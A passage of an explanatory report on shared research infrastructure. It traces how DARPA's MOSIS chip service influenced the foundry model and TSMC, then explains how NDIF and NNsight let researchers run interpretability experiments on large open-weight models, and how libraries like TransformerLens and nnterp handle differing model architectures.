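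Speed was less impressive. DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service* gives a turnaround of four to ten weeks. The average fell only from about ten weeks to eight over the decade, which was still longer than MPC79's 29 days. According to the Good Science Project, the staff chose the slower turnaround because waiting for more designs to join a run lowered the price for everyone on it.

MOSIS also solved a problem of trust. Researchers who hoped to start companies did not want to give their design files to a manufacturer that might become a competitor. Manufacturers were wary of showing outsiders how their factories worked, but both groups were willing to deal with ISI.

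The designs were often ambitious. Jim Clark of Stanford tested part of a graphics processor in MPC79 and then founded Silicon Graphics to develop it. Ron Rivest of MIT submitted a small practice design to MPC79 and then an RSA encryption chip to MPC580. A Stanford group used MOSIS to prototype MIPS, one of the first processors built around a small set of simple instructions. Designers also shared tested circuit parts and software for finding layout errors, so later classes didn't have to start from nothing. MOSIS at first excluded users outside the United States, so researchers in Australia, France, Germany and the Nordic countries set up their own services.

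### From shared wafers to TSMC

Kuan and West argue more broadly that public money changed the structure of the industry by paying for an interface that the established companies had no reason to create. A company that both designs and manufactures chips has little to gain from public design rules and file formats, because customers could take their designs to another factory and new competitors could enter the market without building one. The Defense Department, a large buyer of chips, wanted designs that several factories could make so that it would not depend on one supplier. The US Navy's research office supported Mead for years, and DARPA paid for work at Caltech and then for MOSIS.

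In 1982 Mead and Lewicki predicted that "silicon foundries" would make other people's chips to order. Some US companies already did this, but only to fill spare capacity. They could withdraw it whenever their own products sold well, and many wanted rights to the customer's design. Mead complained about the US companies' lack of interest so often that one of his doctoral students, Marina Chen, wrote to an official in Taiwan, where she had grown up. She and Mead visited that winter and found people who wanted to listen.

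In 1985 Taiwan's industrial research institute recruited Morris Chang, who had spent much of his career at Texas Instruments, and a government minister soon asked him to start a chip company. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened in 1987 with money from the government, the Dutch company Philips and private investors. It was the first company that only manufactured other firms' designs. Chang credits Mead's writing for the basic idea, though Mead had not proposed a factory with no products of its own.

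The plan was risky because hardly any companies designed chips without owning a factory, so TSMC had almost no customers. But Chang had met many designers who wanted to leave their employers and couldn't raise the money for a factory. He later said he had not foreseen the rise of these "fabless" companies and "only hoped for it". They took a long time to become large. Kuan and West list the biggest chip companies in each of seven years between 1985 and 2018. TSMC first appears in 2006, and NVIDIA, a fabless company, in 2018.

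### How much did the shared service cause?

Kuan and West built their case study from interviews, oral histories and documents of the time. It shows convincingly that people in Taiwan heard of the foundry idea from Mead. It can't show what would have happened without MOSIS, because there is no second chip industry to compare with, and much of the testimony comes from people describing their own success.

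Chip demand was booming regardless of MOSIS, and private companies were already starting to offer similar services. SynMOS, a commercial broker between designers and factories, started in September 1980, four months before MOSIS opened. By mid-1982, a trade magazine listed 38 companies that offered foundry services of some kind. At a conference in January 1981, Cohen and Lewicki said they were pleasantly surprised by how many organizations already sold custom fabrication. Wetlesen (1981) argued at the same event that the industry needed new kinds of companies to provide it quickly.

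Contract manufacturing would therefore probably have arrived without MOSIS, perhaps some years later. Universities probably needed public money to get cheap chips for students, while the wider industry probably needed it much less. About 98% of MOSIS's customers paid with money from DARPA, the National Science Foundation or the Defense Department. Commercial firms had little use for a fraction of a wafer, and investors did not think the service would make a good business.

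It is also debatable how much of the interface public money created. Conway devised the λ rules at Xerox, her group there ran MPC79, and Hewlett-Packard made the wafers. DARPA started its large programme of chip research only after MPC79 succeeded. Xerox was not a chip company with a market to protect, so this history supports Kuan and West's point about established companies better than their point about government. The Defense Department still made a substantial contribution by funding Mead's grants and the ARPANET. But DARPA does not seem to have had a settled plan to break up the integrated companies. As Kuan and West acknowledge, it later helped found SEMATECH, a consortium of those companies, to help them compete with Japan.

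The timing also limits how much of the course's spread can be credited to MOSIS. About 12 universities taught the course in 1979–80, and more than 80 did in the 1980–81 school year, which began before MOSIS opened. The textbook, the instructor's guide and the trained lecturers must account for part of that growth. The prospect of getting real chips may account for much of the rest, because MPC79 and MPC580 had already shown that classes could get them. Conway believed that students who never made anything would learn only a theory of design. She may well be right, but nobody compared classes that received chips with classes that did not.

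### The Machine Acquisition Program

The Good Science Project argues that the rapid growth of computing in the 1980s doesn't by itself explain MOSIS's success, because another DARPA project of the same years, the Machine Acquisition Program, was less successful. The program bought computers for researchers in Strategic Computing, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort to advance machine intelligence. ISI ran both the purchasing and MOSIS.

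The Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes the program's first order, in March 1984, for 30 machines built specially to run LISP, then the main language of AI research. They cost $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each. They could exchange data only with other LISP machines, and only one person could use each machine at a time. General-purpose workstations overtook them within a few years. Some of these workstations came from Sun Microsystems, whose co-founder Andreas Bechtolsheim had sent a design to MPC79.

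The Good Science Project thinks MOSIS did better than DARPA's purchase of LISP machines because MOSIS was a broker rather than a purchaser. DARPA could not turn the LISP machines into something else, but MOSIS paid for one run at a time, so it could change factories or processes without writing anything off. In January 1981 it offered only nMOS, the process that the Mead–Conway rules had first described. By 1984 it also offered CMOS, which uses much less power and was replacing nMOS.

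This comparison is more useful than most because MOSIS and the LISP machine project had the same sponsor and contractor and took place during the same boom. It shows that an investment in shared equipment can fail even when the field is growing fast. It is weaker evidence that brokerage made the difference, since MOSIS also had a textbook, a course and thousands of students waiting for chips, while the LISP machines had nothing comparable.

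## How does a shared service for studying model internals work?

NDIF works a little like MOSIS. A researcher sends a file over a network, and the service runs it on shared equipment and sends back the result. With NDIF, the file describes an experiment on a model instead of a chip, and the result usually arrives in seconds instead of weeks. NDIF's users all experiment on the same loaded copy of a model and alter what it computes, so their experiments, unlike chip designs on a shared wafer, could affect one another.

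### One experiment from start to finish

In the three-neuron experiment from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B continues "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher begins on a laptop by giving NNsight the model's name. NNsight builds an empty copy of the model, which has the names and sizes of all the parts but not the weights, so the laptop doesn't have to download about 16 GB. The researcher can then refer to any part of the model, even though the laptop couldn't run it.

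Next, the researcher picks a point in layer 16, about halfway through the model's 32 layers, and three neurons there, numbers 394, 5490 and 8929. One line of code changes them:

`mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10`

Here `mlp.input` stands for the activations at that point, `-1` for the last token of the prompt, and `neurons` for the three numbers. The model computes a separate set of activations for every token. The code changes only the set for the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. Another line marks the model's final scores to be saved.

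When Python reaches the line above, the model has not run yet and there is no activation to overwrite, so the version of NNsight in the paper records the operation for later. It can also test the recorded operations on dummy values that have a size but no content. This catches some mistakes, such as adding two lists of different lengths, before the experiment uses any GPU time.

If the researcher sets `remote=True`, NNsight converts the recorded operations into a text file and sends it to NDIF. Without that setting, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine. NDIF's web server queues the request, then passes it to the machine that already holds Llama 3.1 8B. The model processes the prompt as usual up to the chosen point in layer 16, where the service changes the three activations to 10. The later layers use the altered values, and "lie" gets the highest score.

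NDIF stores the scores and notifies the laptop, which downloads them, picks the highest and prints the corresponding word. The download is about a megabyte, because the model gives a score to each of roughly 128,000 tokens at every position in the prompt. The researcher could reduce it to a single number by picking the highest score in the remote part of the code. This makes no difference for one short prompt, but an experiment with thousands of long prompts may be impractical without it.

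The researcher's code would look the same for Llama 3.1 405B, although NDIF has to split that model across several GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of the weights and receives the full list of operations. The service handles activations that are split between GPUs, so researchers don't have to write code for this as they would if they ran a large model on their own.

A request can also contain several runs, so that a value from one run can be used in the next without first being sent back to the user's laptop. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code that uses this to train a probe, a small model that predicts something from another model's activations. The service trains the probe where the large model runs and sends back only the finished probe.

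### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the recorded experiment an intervention graph. A graph in this sense is a set of points joined by arrows. The model's own computation is already a graph, which they write as

C = (V, A, E)

V is the set of variables, which are the values the computation produces. A is the set of operations, such as a multiplication. E is the set of arrows, each leading from a variable to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the variable it produces. Each operation produces exactly one variable, but any number of operations may use that variable.

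The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two kinds of arrow join it to the model:

- A getter leads from a variable in the model to an operation in the edit, so that the edit can read an activation. The set of getters is G ⊆ V × A′.
- A setter leads from a variable in the edit to an operation in the model, so that the edit can replace an activation. The set of setters is S ⊆ V′ × A.

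In the toy example of the whale, a neuron's activation of 8, multiplied by 0.5, gave "no" a score of 4 against 3 for "yes". A researcher might want to halve the activation instead of setting it to 0. A getter carries the 8 to a new operation that halves it, and a setter carries the resulting 4 to the model's multiplication by 0.5, in place of the 8. The score for "no" falls to 2, so the model's answer becomes "yes".

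An edit must not depend on its own consequences. If it reads a variable v and writes to an operation a, no chain of arrows may lead from a to v. If the researcher tried to set the neuron equal to the score for "no", the neuron and the score would each depend on the other, and the computer could not compute either one first. The edit itself must not contain cycles either.

A single run can write to an early layer and read from a later one, as long as the values it writes don't depend on the values it reads. For example, the three-neuron experiment writes 10s at layer 16 and reads the final scores, but the 10s don't depend on those scores. To copy a late activation into an early layer, a researcher can run the model twice, reading in the first run and writing in the second.

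The graph describes the whole experiment in a plain text format, separately from the machine that runs it, so another group can repeat the experiment without rebuilding the setup. NDIF also uses the graph to find values that no later operation needs. It deletes these immediately to free memory, so researchers have to mark the values they want to keep.

### What current versions do instead

NNsight no longer uses the recorded graph. According to its April 2026 repository guide, the library extracts the text of the researcher's code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the model. The thread waits until the model reaches the chosen layer, edits the real activation and then lets the model continue. For remote experiments, the library now sends source code.

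Researchers will hardly notice the change in simple experiments. The package page for NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, still shows a short block of ordinary-looking code with `remote=True`. The change helps mainly in more complicated experiments. While the older version was recording, each activation was only a placeholder, so repeating a step over a dataset required NNsight's own kind of loop. In the newer version, the thread has the actual value, so an ordinary instruction such as "if this activation is above 5, set it to 0" works.

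In exchange, researchers have to write their steps in the order the model reaches them. The older version could handle code that mentioned layer 20 before layer 5, but in the newer one, a thread that has waited for layer 20 has already missed layer 5. Cycles are still not allowed, since an edit can't use a value that the model hasn't computed yet.

Getters and setters are still a good description of what an experiment does to a model. But the change probably makes old experiments harder to repeat, because source code may depend on particular versions of Python and other software. A list of basic operations should stay usable for longer.

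### Sharing one copy of the model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built co-tenancy so that the service finishes one request on the loaded model before starting the next. If the next user after the three-neuron experiment wants to read layer 20 on a different prompt, the result must be the same as if nobody had changed layer 16.

NDIF applies each edit only to the values of a single run and removes it afterwards. Users can't access the shared weights, and an experiment that changes weights works on a copy. Before NNsight can send a request, it has to fetch the model's description from Hugging Face, where developers control who can access their models. This permission check happens on the user's side, which is good enough for weights the user could download anyway, but a closed model would need a stricter check.

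The graph also provided protection because the server received a list of known operations instead of a program. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, whose users attach arbitrary code to the model. If users shared a copy of the model, one person's code could corrupt everyone's results, so each user needs a separate copy. NNsight now sends source code, so the contrast is weaker, and NDIF's safety depends more on how tightly its servers restrict that code, for example by blocking access to files and stopping runs that take too long.

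When requests take turns, users don't interfere with each other's results, but they may have to wait. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. As the number of users grew, the median response time rose roughly in proportion and response times became less predictable, as expected in a queue. For example, if each request takes half a second and 100 arrive together, the last person waits 50 seconds for a result.

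Each simulated request was tiny, with a prompt of at most 24 tokens and only one layer's output to fetch. A user who trains a probe for ten minutes, by contrast, could hold up everyone waiting behind them. The developers planned to let the model process several users' prompts in one batch, with each experiment confined to its own rows of the batch. Batching would help a lot with short experiments but much less with long ones.

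### Other ways to reach a large model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF with three alternatives. The most common is a private allocation on a supercomputer, where a researcher reserves whole machines and loads the model onto them. In Petals, volunteers each host a few layers of a model on their own computers and pass the computation from one computer to the next. The third, Garçon, is the closest to NDIF in purpose.

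| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where the researcher's edit runs | Who shares a loaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private allocation | machines reserved for one researcher | on the same machines | nobody |
| Petals | volunteers' computers | on the researcher's computer | all users |
| Garçon | Anthropic's cluster | on the same cluster | nobody |
| NDIF | a public computing centre | on the same machines | all users |

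Petals avoids the security problem because nobody runs a stranger's code. But to edit an activation, the researcher has to download it in the middle of a run, change it and send it back. Suppose the experiment has 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The output of one layer is then

32 × 20 × 16,384 values × 2 bytes = 21 MB

Over a connection that carries 60 MB per second, this transfer takes 0.35 seconds each way, or 0.7 seconds for each layer the researcher edits. Editing all 126 layers would add nearly a minute and a half to every run. With NDIF, the researcher sends only the instructions at the start and can get back a single number per prompt at the end.

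The measurements fit this explanation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed NDIF and Petals on a server with one GPU and a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast at returning the model's final activations, but NDIF was much faster when the researchers edited intermediate activations. The test favored Petals in one respect, because a real chain of volunteers would pass data between many computers, some of them on slow connections. But Petals was built mainly for plain inference (running a model to get its output), and it doesn't need anyone to pay for a central cluster.

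### How much time a loaded model saves

The comparison with a private allocation used activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another. For example, Llama 3.1 8B completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". If the researcher replaces one of the layer 5 activations for "Louvre" with the matching one from a sentence about the Colosseum, the answer changes to "Rome". This is evidence that the activation carries information about which building the sentence mentions.

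Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed such an experiment on 32 sentences at once, using OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta. These are some of their results, in seconds:

| Weights | Private: loading | Private: running | Private: total | NDIF: setup | NDIF: running | NDIF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
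| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 6.40 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 25.59 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 3.16 |

The totals suggest that NDIF may start to lead at a model size a little below the 3 billion weights that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give, but its lead at 1.3 billion weights is not much larger than the variation in the measurements.

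Running a model takes longer on NDIF than on a private copy at every model size, so NDIF saves time only by skipping the loading, which a researcher with a private copy does only once. With the largest model, each further run takes 0.85 seconds longer on NDIF, so the private copy catches up in total time after 28 runs in a row. With Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load in a separate test, it catches up after 114.

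Speed is therefore a fairly weak reason to share a model, at least for someone who already has the machines and the weights. The stronger reason is that sharing reduces idle time. If a researcher does those 28 runs with five minutes of thought between them, the session lasts about two and a quarter hours, but the GPUs compute for only 53 seconds. At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, the four GPUs in the test machine would cost about $27, nearly all of it for waiting. On a shared copy, other people's experiments can run during those waits.

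The timings also leave out queueing and download time. A private allocation usually has its own queue, which can last for hours at a busy computing centre. Loading 66 billion weights in 24 seconds means reading at least 5.6 GB per second, so the weights must already have been on a fast disk nearby, whereas a newcomer would have to download them first.

### The European pilot

The best evidence about how people use such a service comes from eDIF, the Ansbach pilot that Heithoff and colleagues ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The 16 participants came from seven countries, and the team chose them partly because their work needed a lot of computing power.

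Requests were sparse at first and peaked at more than 700 in one day during the last week. Heithoff and colleagues read the rise as a sign that users were growing more comfortable with the system, but the approaching deadline may explain it just as well. Even the peak was fairly modest, since 700 requests a day is about one every two minutes and a short program can send hundreds.

Users rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more. Heithoff and colleagues say that few participants gave feedback. The reported fractions exactly fit six respondents (three, two and one), so the ratings probably leave out most users, including any who lost interest.

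Users complained that downloading activations sometimes took as long as 30 minutes, that the server occasionally froze, and that some experiments crashed when the model was on more than one GPU. They wanted the software to retry automatically after a lost connection. They also wanted to train sparse autoencoders on the server, which would avoid many of the large downloads.

Much of the memory sat idle. The three main models took up all eight GPUs:

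| Model | Memory for weights | GPUs | Memory on those GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.25 GB | 1 | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 GB | 2 | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 141 GB | 5 | 240 GB |

At 2 bytes per weight, the weights filled about 157 of 384 GB, or 41%. Models also need memory for activations, but GPT-2 Small needs less than 48 GB. The team had to find the right number of GPUs for each model by trial and error, and two models could not share a GPU.

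The users mostly worked with the two smaller models and only occasionally with the largest, which occupied five of the eight GPUs, even though they had asked for heavy computing and had free access to a model with 70 billion weights. Six weeks may have been too short to move a project to a larger model, and crashes on split models would have discouraged people. Still, this pattern of use supports the view that many interpretability researchers study small models by choice. At the end, more compact models were among the most common requests, though participants also asked for larger ones.

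### NDIF in late 2026

NDIF is free, and a researcher can start by installing NNsight and registering for a key, as NDIF's *Get Started* explains. Only research and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator may use the publicly funded machines, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone in the world may install the software on their own hardware, as the Ansbach team did. NDIF also offers Workbench, a website for running experiments without writing code.

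The machines belong to Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory and an A40 has 48 GB, so the large machine has 1,128 GB of GPU memory and each of the others has 192 GB.

The same page marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". NDIF apparently keeps hot models loaded and loads warm ones when somebody asks for them. It would need this distinction because the H200 machine can hold either of the warm models but not both. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, and DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 GB at 1 byte per weight, the precision at which DeepSeek released it. At the loading speeds in the benchmarks, switching between them would take a few minutes. The researcher who asks for a warm model therefore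 has to wait for it to load, a delay that NDIF was supposed to remove, but other people can then use the model until NDIF unloads it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for NDIF. Even at half a byte per weight, it would take up about 1,500 GB, more than the large machine can hold. The six smaller machines have another 1,152 GB between them, but splitting one model across such different GPUs would be slow and would leave almost no room for anything else. So NDIF has made the largest open-weight models of 2024 and early 2025 available to people who couldn't run them, but the best ones from late 2026 need bigger machines. Older models do have a scientific advantage, because researchers can compare a new result with many earlier ones on the same model.

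Besides the models on the front page, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* offers others on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different stages of training. Researchers can use these to find out when an ability or a fault first appeared.

The number of people who use the service is harder to determine. In June 2026, NDIF counted more than 110 papers that had used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online discussion group. But NNsight also works without the service, and people can join the group without using either. A separate April list of 32 papers that used NDIF is a better guide to remote use.

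Demand could also rise quickly if coding agents write the experiments. NNsight now comes with instruction files for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent running overnight could easily send more requests than the whole Ansbach pilot received on its busiest day, so per-user limits would matter more than they did when people had to type every experiment.

### What ordinary inference services leave out

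Several public computing centres already run open-weight models for scientists. ALCF, the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, opened such a service in 2025. In its first phase, dozens of users ran millions of tasks. One team sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished its evaluation in about 40% less time than setting up the models by hand would have taken. Jetstream2 (2025), a research cloud for US academics, reported that 191 people used its service's web page in the first three months.

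Like NDIF, these services solve the problem of cost, and they are enough for research that needs only a model's answers, such as a test of how often it gives dangerous advice. But users can't read or change the model's activations. ALCF's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, which makes it easy to connect to existing programs. A request in this format contains a prompt and a few settings, so users can't request the activation of a specific neuron, such as neuron 394 in layer 16.

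Interpretability research also differs in its need for a stable model. ALCF points out that commercial models can change without notice and that its own service gives scientists more control. But public services change their models too, and Jetstream2 replaced Llama 3.3 with Llama 4 Scout within those three months. A chemist who wants good answers may welcome the newer model, but an interpretability researcher would lose the object of study, because a neuron in one model has no counterpart with the same number and role in another.

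The gap between the two kinds of service may narrow. Many inference services use a program called vLLM, which is fast partly because it processes many users' prompts together. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues listed vLLM among the systems that gave no access to a model's internals. NNsight now supports vLLM, so a centre that already uses vLLM could add this access without building a second system. The centre would then have to run researchers' code on its machines, which is a much greater security risk than accepting prompts. It would also have to deliver activations, which take up thousands of times as much space as text.

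## How can one experiment run on many models?

Researchers who find something in one model usually want to know whether it holds in others. On a service like NDIF, they can switch models by changing little more than a name at the top of the code. But the rest of the code often fails, because developers build their models differently and give the parts different names.

### The same part under different names

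Most open-weight models can run on Transformers, a library from Hugging Face in which each model is a tree of named parts. The list of layers is named `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so code that uses `transformer.h` stops with an error on Llama.

The names also differ inside each layer, which has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) contains the neurons. TransformerLens and nnterp are two libraries that replace the developers' names with a single set, though each has its own set:

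| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | TransformerLens | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `blocks` | `layers` |
| Attention within a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` | `self_attn` |
| Normalization after the last layer | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` | `ln_final` |

Translating the names by hand is easy for one experiment and one new model, but the work multiplies as researchers run more experiments on more architectures (designs that many models may share). With common names, each architecture needs only one adapter, much as each chip-design program needed only one converter once CIF existed.

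### Rewriting every model

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In the project's *Transformer Lens*, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" and modelling the main features on Garçon, Anthropic's internal system. Until version 3, the library contained its own general-purpose transformer and loaded each model's weights into it. Every model then had the same parts with the same names, so an experiment written for GPT-2 could run on Llama.

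The drawback was that someone had to fit each new architecture into this general-purpose transformer. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, and requests for others piled up. Any difference between the rewritten model and the original could also introduce a bug.

Some differences were deliberate. By default, the library simplified the weights in ways that leave a model's predictions unchanged apart from rounding. One simplification, folding, merges two multiplications into one. For example, suppose a normalization step produces 5, the model multiplies it by a learned 2 to get 10, and the next weight is 3, giving 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. Folding removes the 2 and changes the weight to 6. The result is still 5 × 6 = 30, but the activation entering the last multiplication is now 5 instead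 of 10. If a researcher sets that activation to 10, the original model still gives 30, but the folded one gives 60.

Another simplification, centring, shifts the final scores so they average zero. In the toy example of the whale, "no" scored 4 and "yes" scored 3. After centring, they score 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is still 1, so the probabilities are the same, but a researcher who reports the raw score for "no" now gets 0.5 instead of 4.

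These steps make some analyses easier, but they also take time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four libraries on one machine with Llama 3.1 8B. One of them was baukit, an earlier toolkit by Bau for reading and editing activations. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Loading the model | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.335 |
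| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 |

They think TransformerLens probably took longer to load because it converted the weights into its standard form. The extra 15 seconds hardly matter to someone who loads a model once and works with it all day. The experiment ran equally fast on all four. But with the smaller GPT2-XL, patching took 0.21 seconds in TransformerLens and 0.07 seconds in the others.

### Wrapping the original code

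NNsight runs the developer's model in its original Hugging Face code and adds only the means to read and change values, so the computation is exact. A new model works as soon as Hugging Face supports it, but the researcher has to use the model's own names for its parts.

pyvene, a 2024 library by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, also attaches to an existing model. Its users fill in a configuration that describes the intervention, instead of writing out each step. It works at a higher level than NNsight and can run on top of it.

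Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a thin layer over NNsight that adds common names without replacing the original code. Loading a model with it involves three things:

1. **Renaming.** The library looks up the model's architecture in a list of renaming rules. For GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers` and `attn` becomes `self_attn`. The old names keep working. A researcher with an unlisted model can supply the rules for it.
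2. **Uniform inputs and outputs.** Some layers return their activations directly, and others return them inside a tuple, a Python container that can hold several items. `model.layers_output[5]` always gives the activations themselves, and researchers can use the same expression to overwrite them. Attention and the MLP have similar commands.
3. **Tests.** The library runs the model briefly and checks that the outputs have the expected shapes and that changing an activation changes the result. If the researcher has asked for attention probabilities, it checks that they sum to 1. It also tests that skipping layers respects the order of the computation.

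The shares a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens must sum to 1, so a total of 1.7 would mean the library had found the wrong numbers.

With this in place, a researcher can run the logit lens on GPT-2 and then on Llama by changing only the model's name. The logit lens is a common method that applies the model's final scoring step to the activations after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. For a question about the capital of France, it might show the layer at which "Paris" becomes the top answer.

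Dumas reports 16 supported architecture families in the abstract and 21 later in the paper. An appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests, four of them with incomplete support for attention probabilities. Part of the discrepancy may come from how one counts, for example whether Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are one family or two.

The common names also covered only some of a model's parts. The three-neuron experiment, which made Llama say "lie" instead of "truth", changes values in the middle of an MLP. Dumas listed standard access to those values as future work, so a researcher would still have needed the model's own names to run it.

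### The version 4.54 failure

A library that wraps someone else's code can break when that code changes. Llama and Qwen layers in Hugging Face's Transformers library used to return a tuple with the activations as its first item. Version 4.54, released in July 2025, made them return the activations directly. Dumas writes that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

An example shows why nobody would get an error message. Suppose a researcher runs 32 prompts of 20 tokens each through Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers output 4,096 values per token. The researcher wants to set a layer's output for the last token of every prompt to zero:

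`layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0`

In the old version, `output[0]` takes the activations out of the tuple, and `[:, -1]` selects the last token of each prompt. The line overwrites 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values. In the new version there is no tuple, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt, and `[:, -1]` selects the last of the 4,096 values for each of its tokens, which means the line overwrites only 20 values. The code runs to the end and the model's answers barely change, so the researcher may conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

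A check with one prompt could miss a closely related error. The line `layer.output[0][:] = 0` is meant to erase a layer's whole output. In the new version, it erases only the first prompt's output, so it still works with a single prompt, but in a batch of 32 it leaves the output for the other 31 unchanged.

The release notes would not have helped much, because Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* does not include the new return type among the six breaking changes it lists. The notes do describe a clean-up that shortened the standard Llama files to 500 lines and moved the handling of optional outputs elsewhere. This clean-up probably introduced the new return type.

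According to Dumas, the tests nnterp runs when it loads a model caught the problem on the first day. The shape check is the kind of test that would catch it. This is a good result for a check that takes little effort, but it protected only nnterp users. Nobody seems to have counted the affected experiments. Researchers who had pinned their software to an older version were safe, but they could not load models that needed the new one.

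Tests like these may be more useful than the common names. A wrong name stops the program and a coding agent can fix it in a minute, but the wrong 20 values produce a plausible result that a person or an agent could easily accept.

### TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerLens also moved to wrapping in April 2026. The new system keeps each model's Hugging Face code and adds an adapter, one per architecture, that gives the parts the same names across models. Bryce Meyer designed it, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had taken over as primary maintainer in February, finished it. At release it supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

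Some adapters do more than rename parts of a model. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and uses them to determine what each token takes from the others. GPT-2 computes all three in one multiplication, so its smallest version produces a single list of 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers per token. Many other models compute them separately. The GPT-2 adapter splits the list into three, so researchers can access the keys the same way in both kinds of model.

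The new version no longer folds or centres the weights unless the user asks for it. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. A researcher who moves an old experiment over and forgets to turn on compatibility mode gets the raw activations under the same names. In the folding example, the researcher would read 10 where the old version gave 5, again without an error.

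At release, the new system also lacked the old options for splitting a model across several GPUs, so NNsight was the safer choice for very large models.

New architectures appear often and still need adapters. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists five models added between 10 and 17 November 2026, though some may reuse an older architecture. Larson has been building a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters. This seems a good task for an AI model because a test suite quickly checks each draft by comparing the adapted model's outputs with the original's.

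Both libraries now depend on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which keeps changing. Version 5 of Transformers, released in January 2026, was its first major release in five years and contained 1,200 commits (sets of code changes), according to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. It also changed how Transformers loads model weights.

### What the tests miss

Comparing an adapted model's final outputs with the original's catches errors in the computation, but not in the labels. If an adapter labeled layer 6 as "layer 5", the outputs would still match.

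TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* appears to contain an error of this kind. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, a running total kept for each token. The old library had one name for what attention adds and another for the total after the addition. If the total is 7 and attention adds 2, the first value is 2 and the second is 9. The documentation gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both, so at least one entry must be wrong. The mistake may be only in the documentation, but a shape test could not confirm this, because both values are lists of the same length.

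nnterp's tests have similar gaps. Attention probabilities from the wrong layer also sum to 1, and changing the wrong neuron usually also affects the result. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and not as guarantees of correctness.

A stronger method is to compare intermediate values from separately written tools. Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, released interp-engine in August 2026, with 34 standard places to read or change a model. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) reports comparing interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other tools and Hugging Face's code. He found several wrong outputs in the other tools. He doesn't list the errors there, so it is hard to tell how serious they were, but they show that respected tools can be wrong without their users noticing.

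Comparing results between tools is most informative when the tools are independent. Two libraries that wrap the same Hugging Face code will agree even where that code is wrong. The old TransformerLens was a better check because it had its own version of each model, and the field loses some of that independence as more tools share the same code.

By default, interp-engine runs on vLLM, a fast program that many inference services use. Lin reports that one large model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, produces more than 40 times as much output per second this way as with Hugging Face's library. A speedup this large could matter more to a research group than any difference in naming. It also gives people a reason to keep maintaining common tools even though agents can now write code. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes another tool for reading activations in vLLM, reports that coding agents struggled to reason about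 vLLM's internals.

### What a common interface cannot hide

Some differences between models remain however well the names match.

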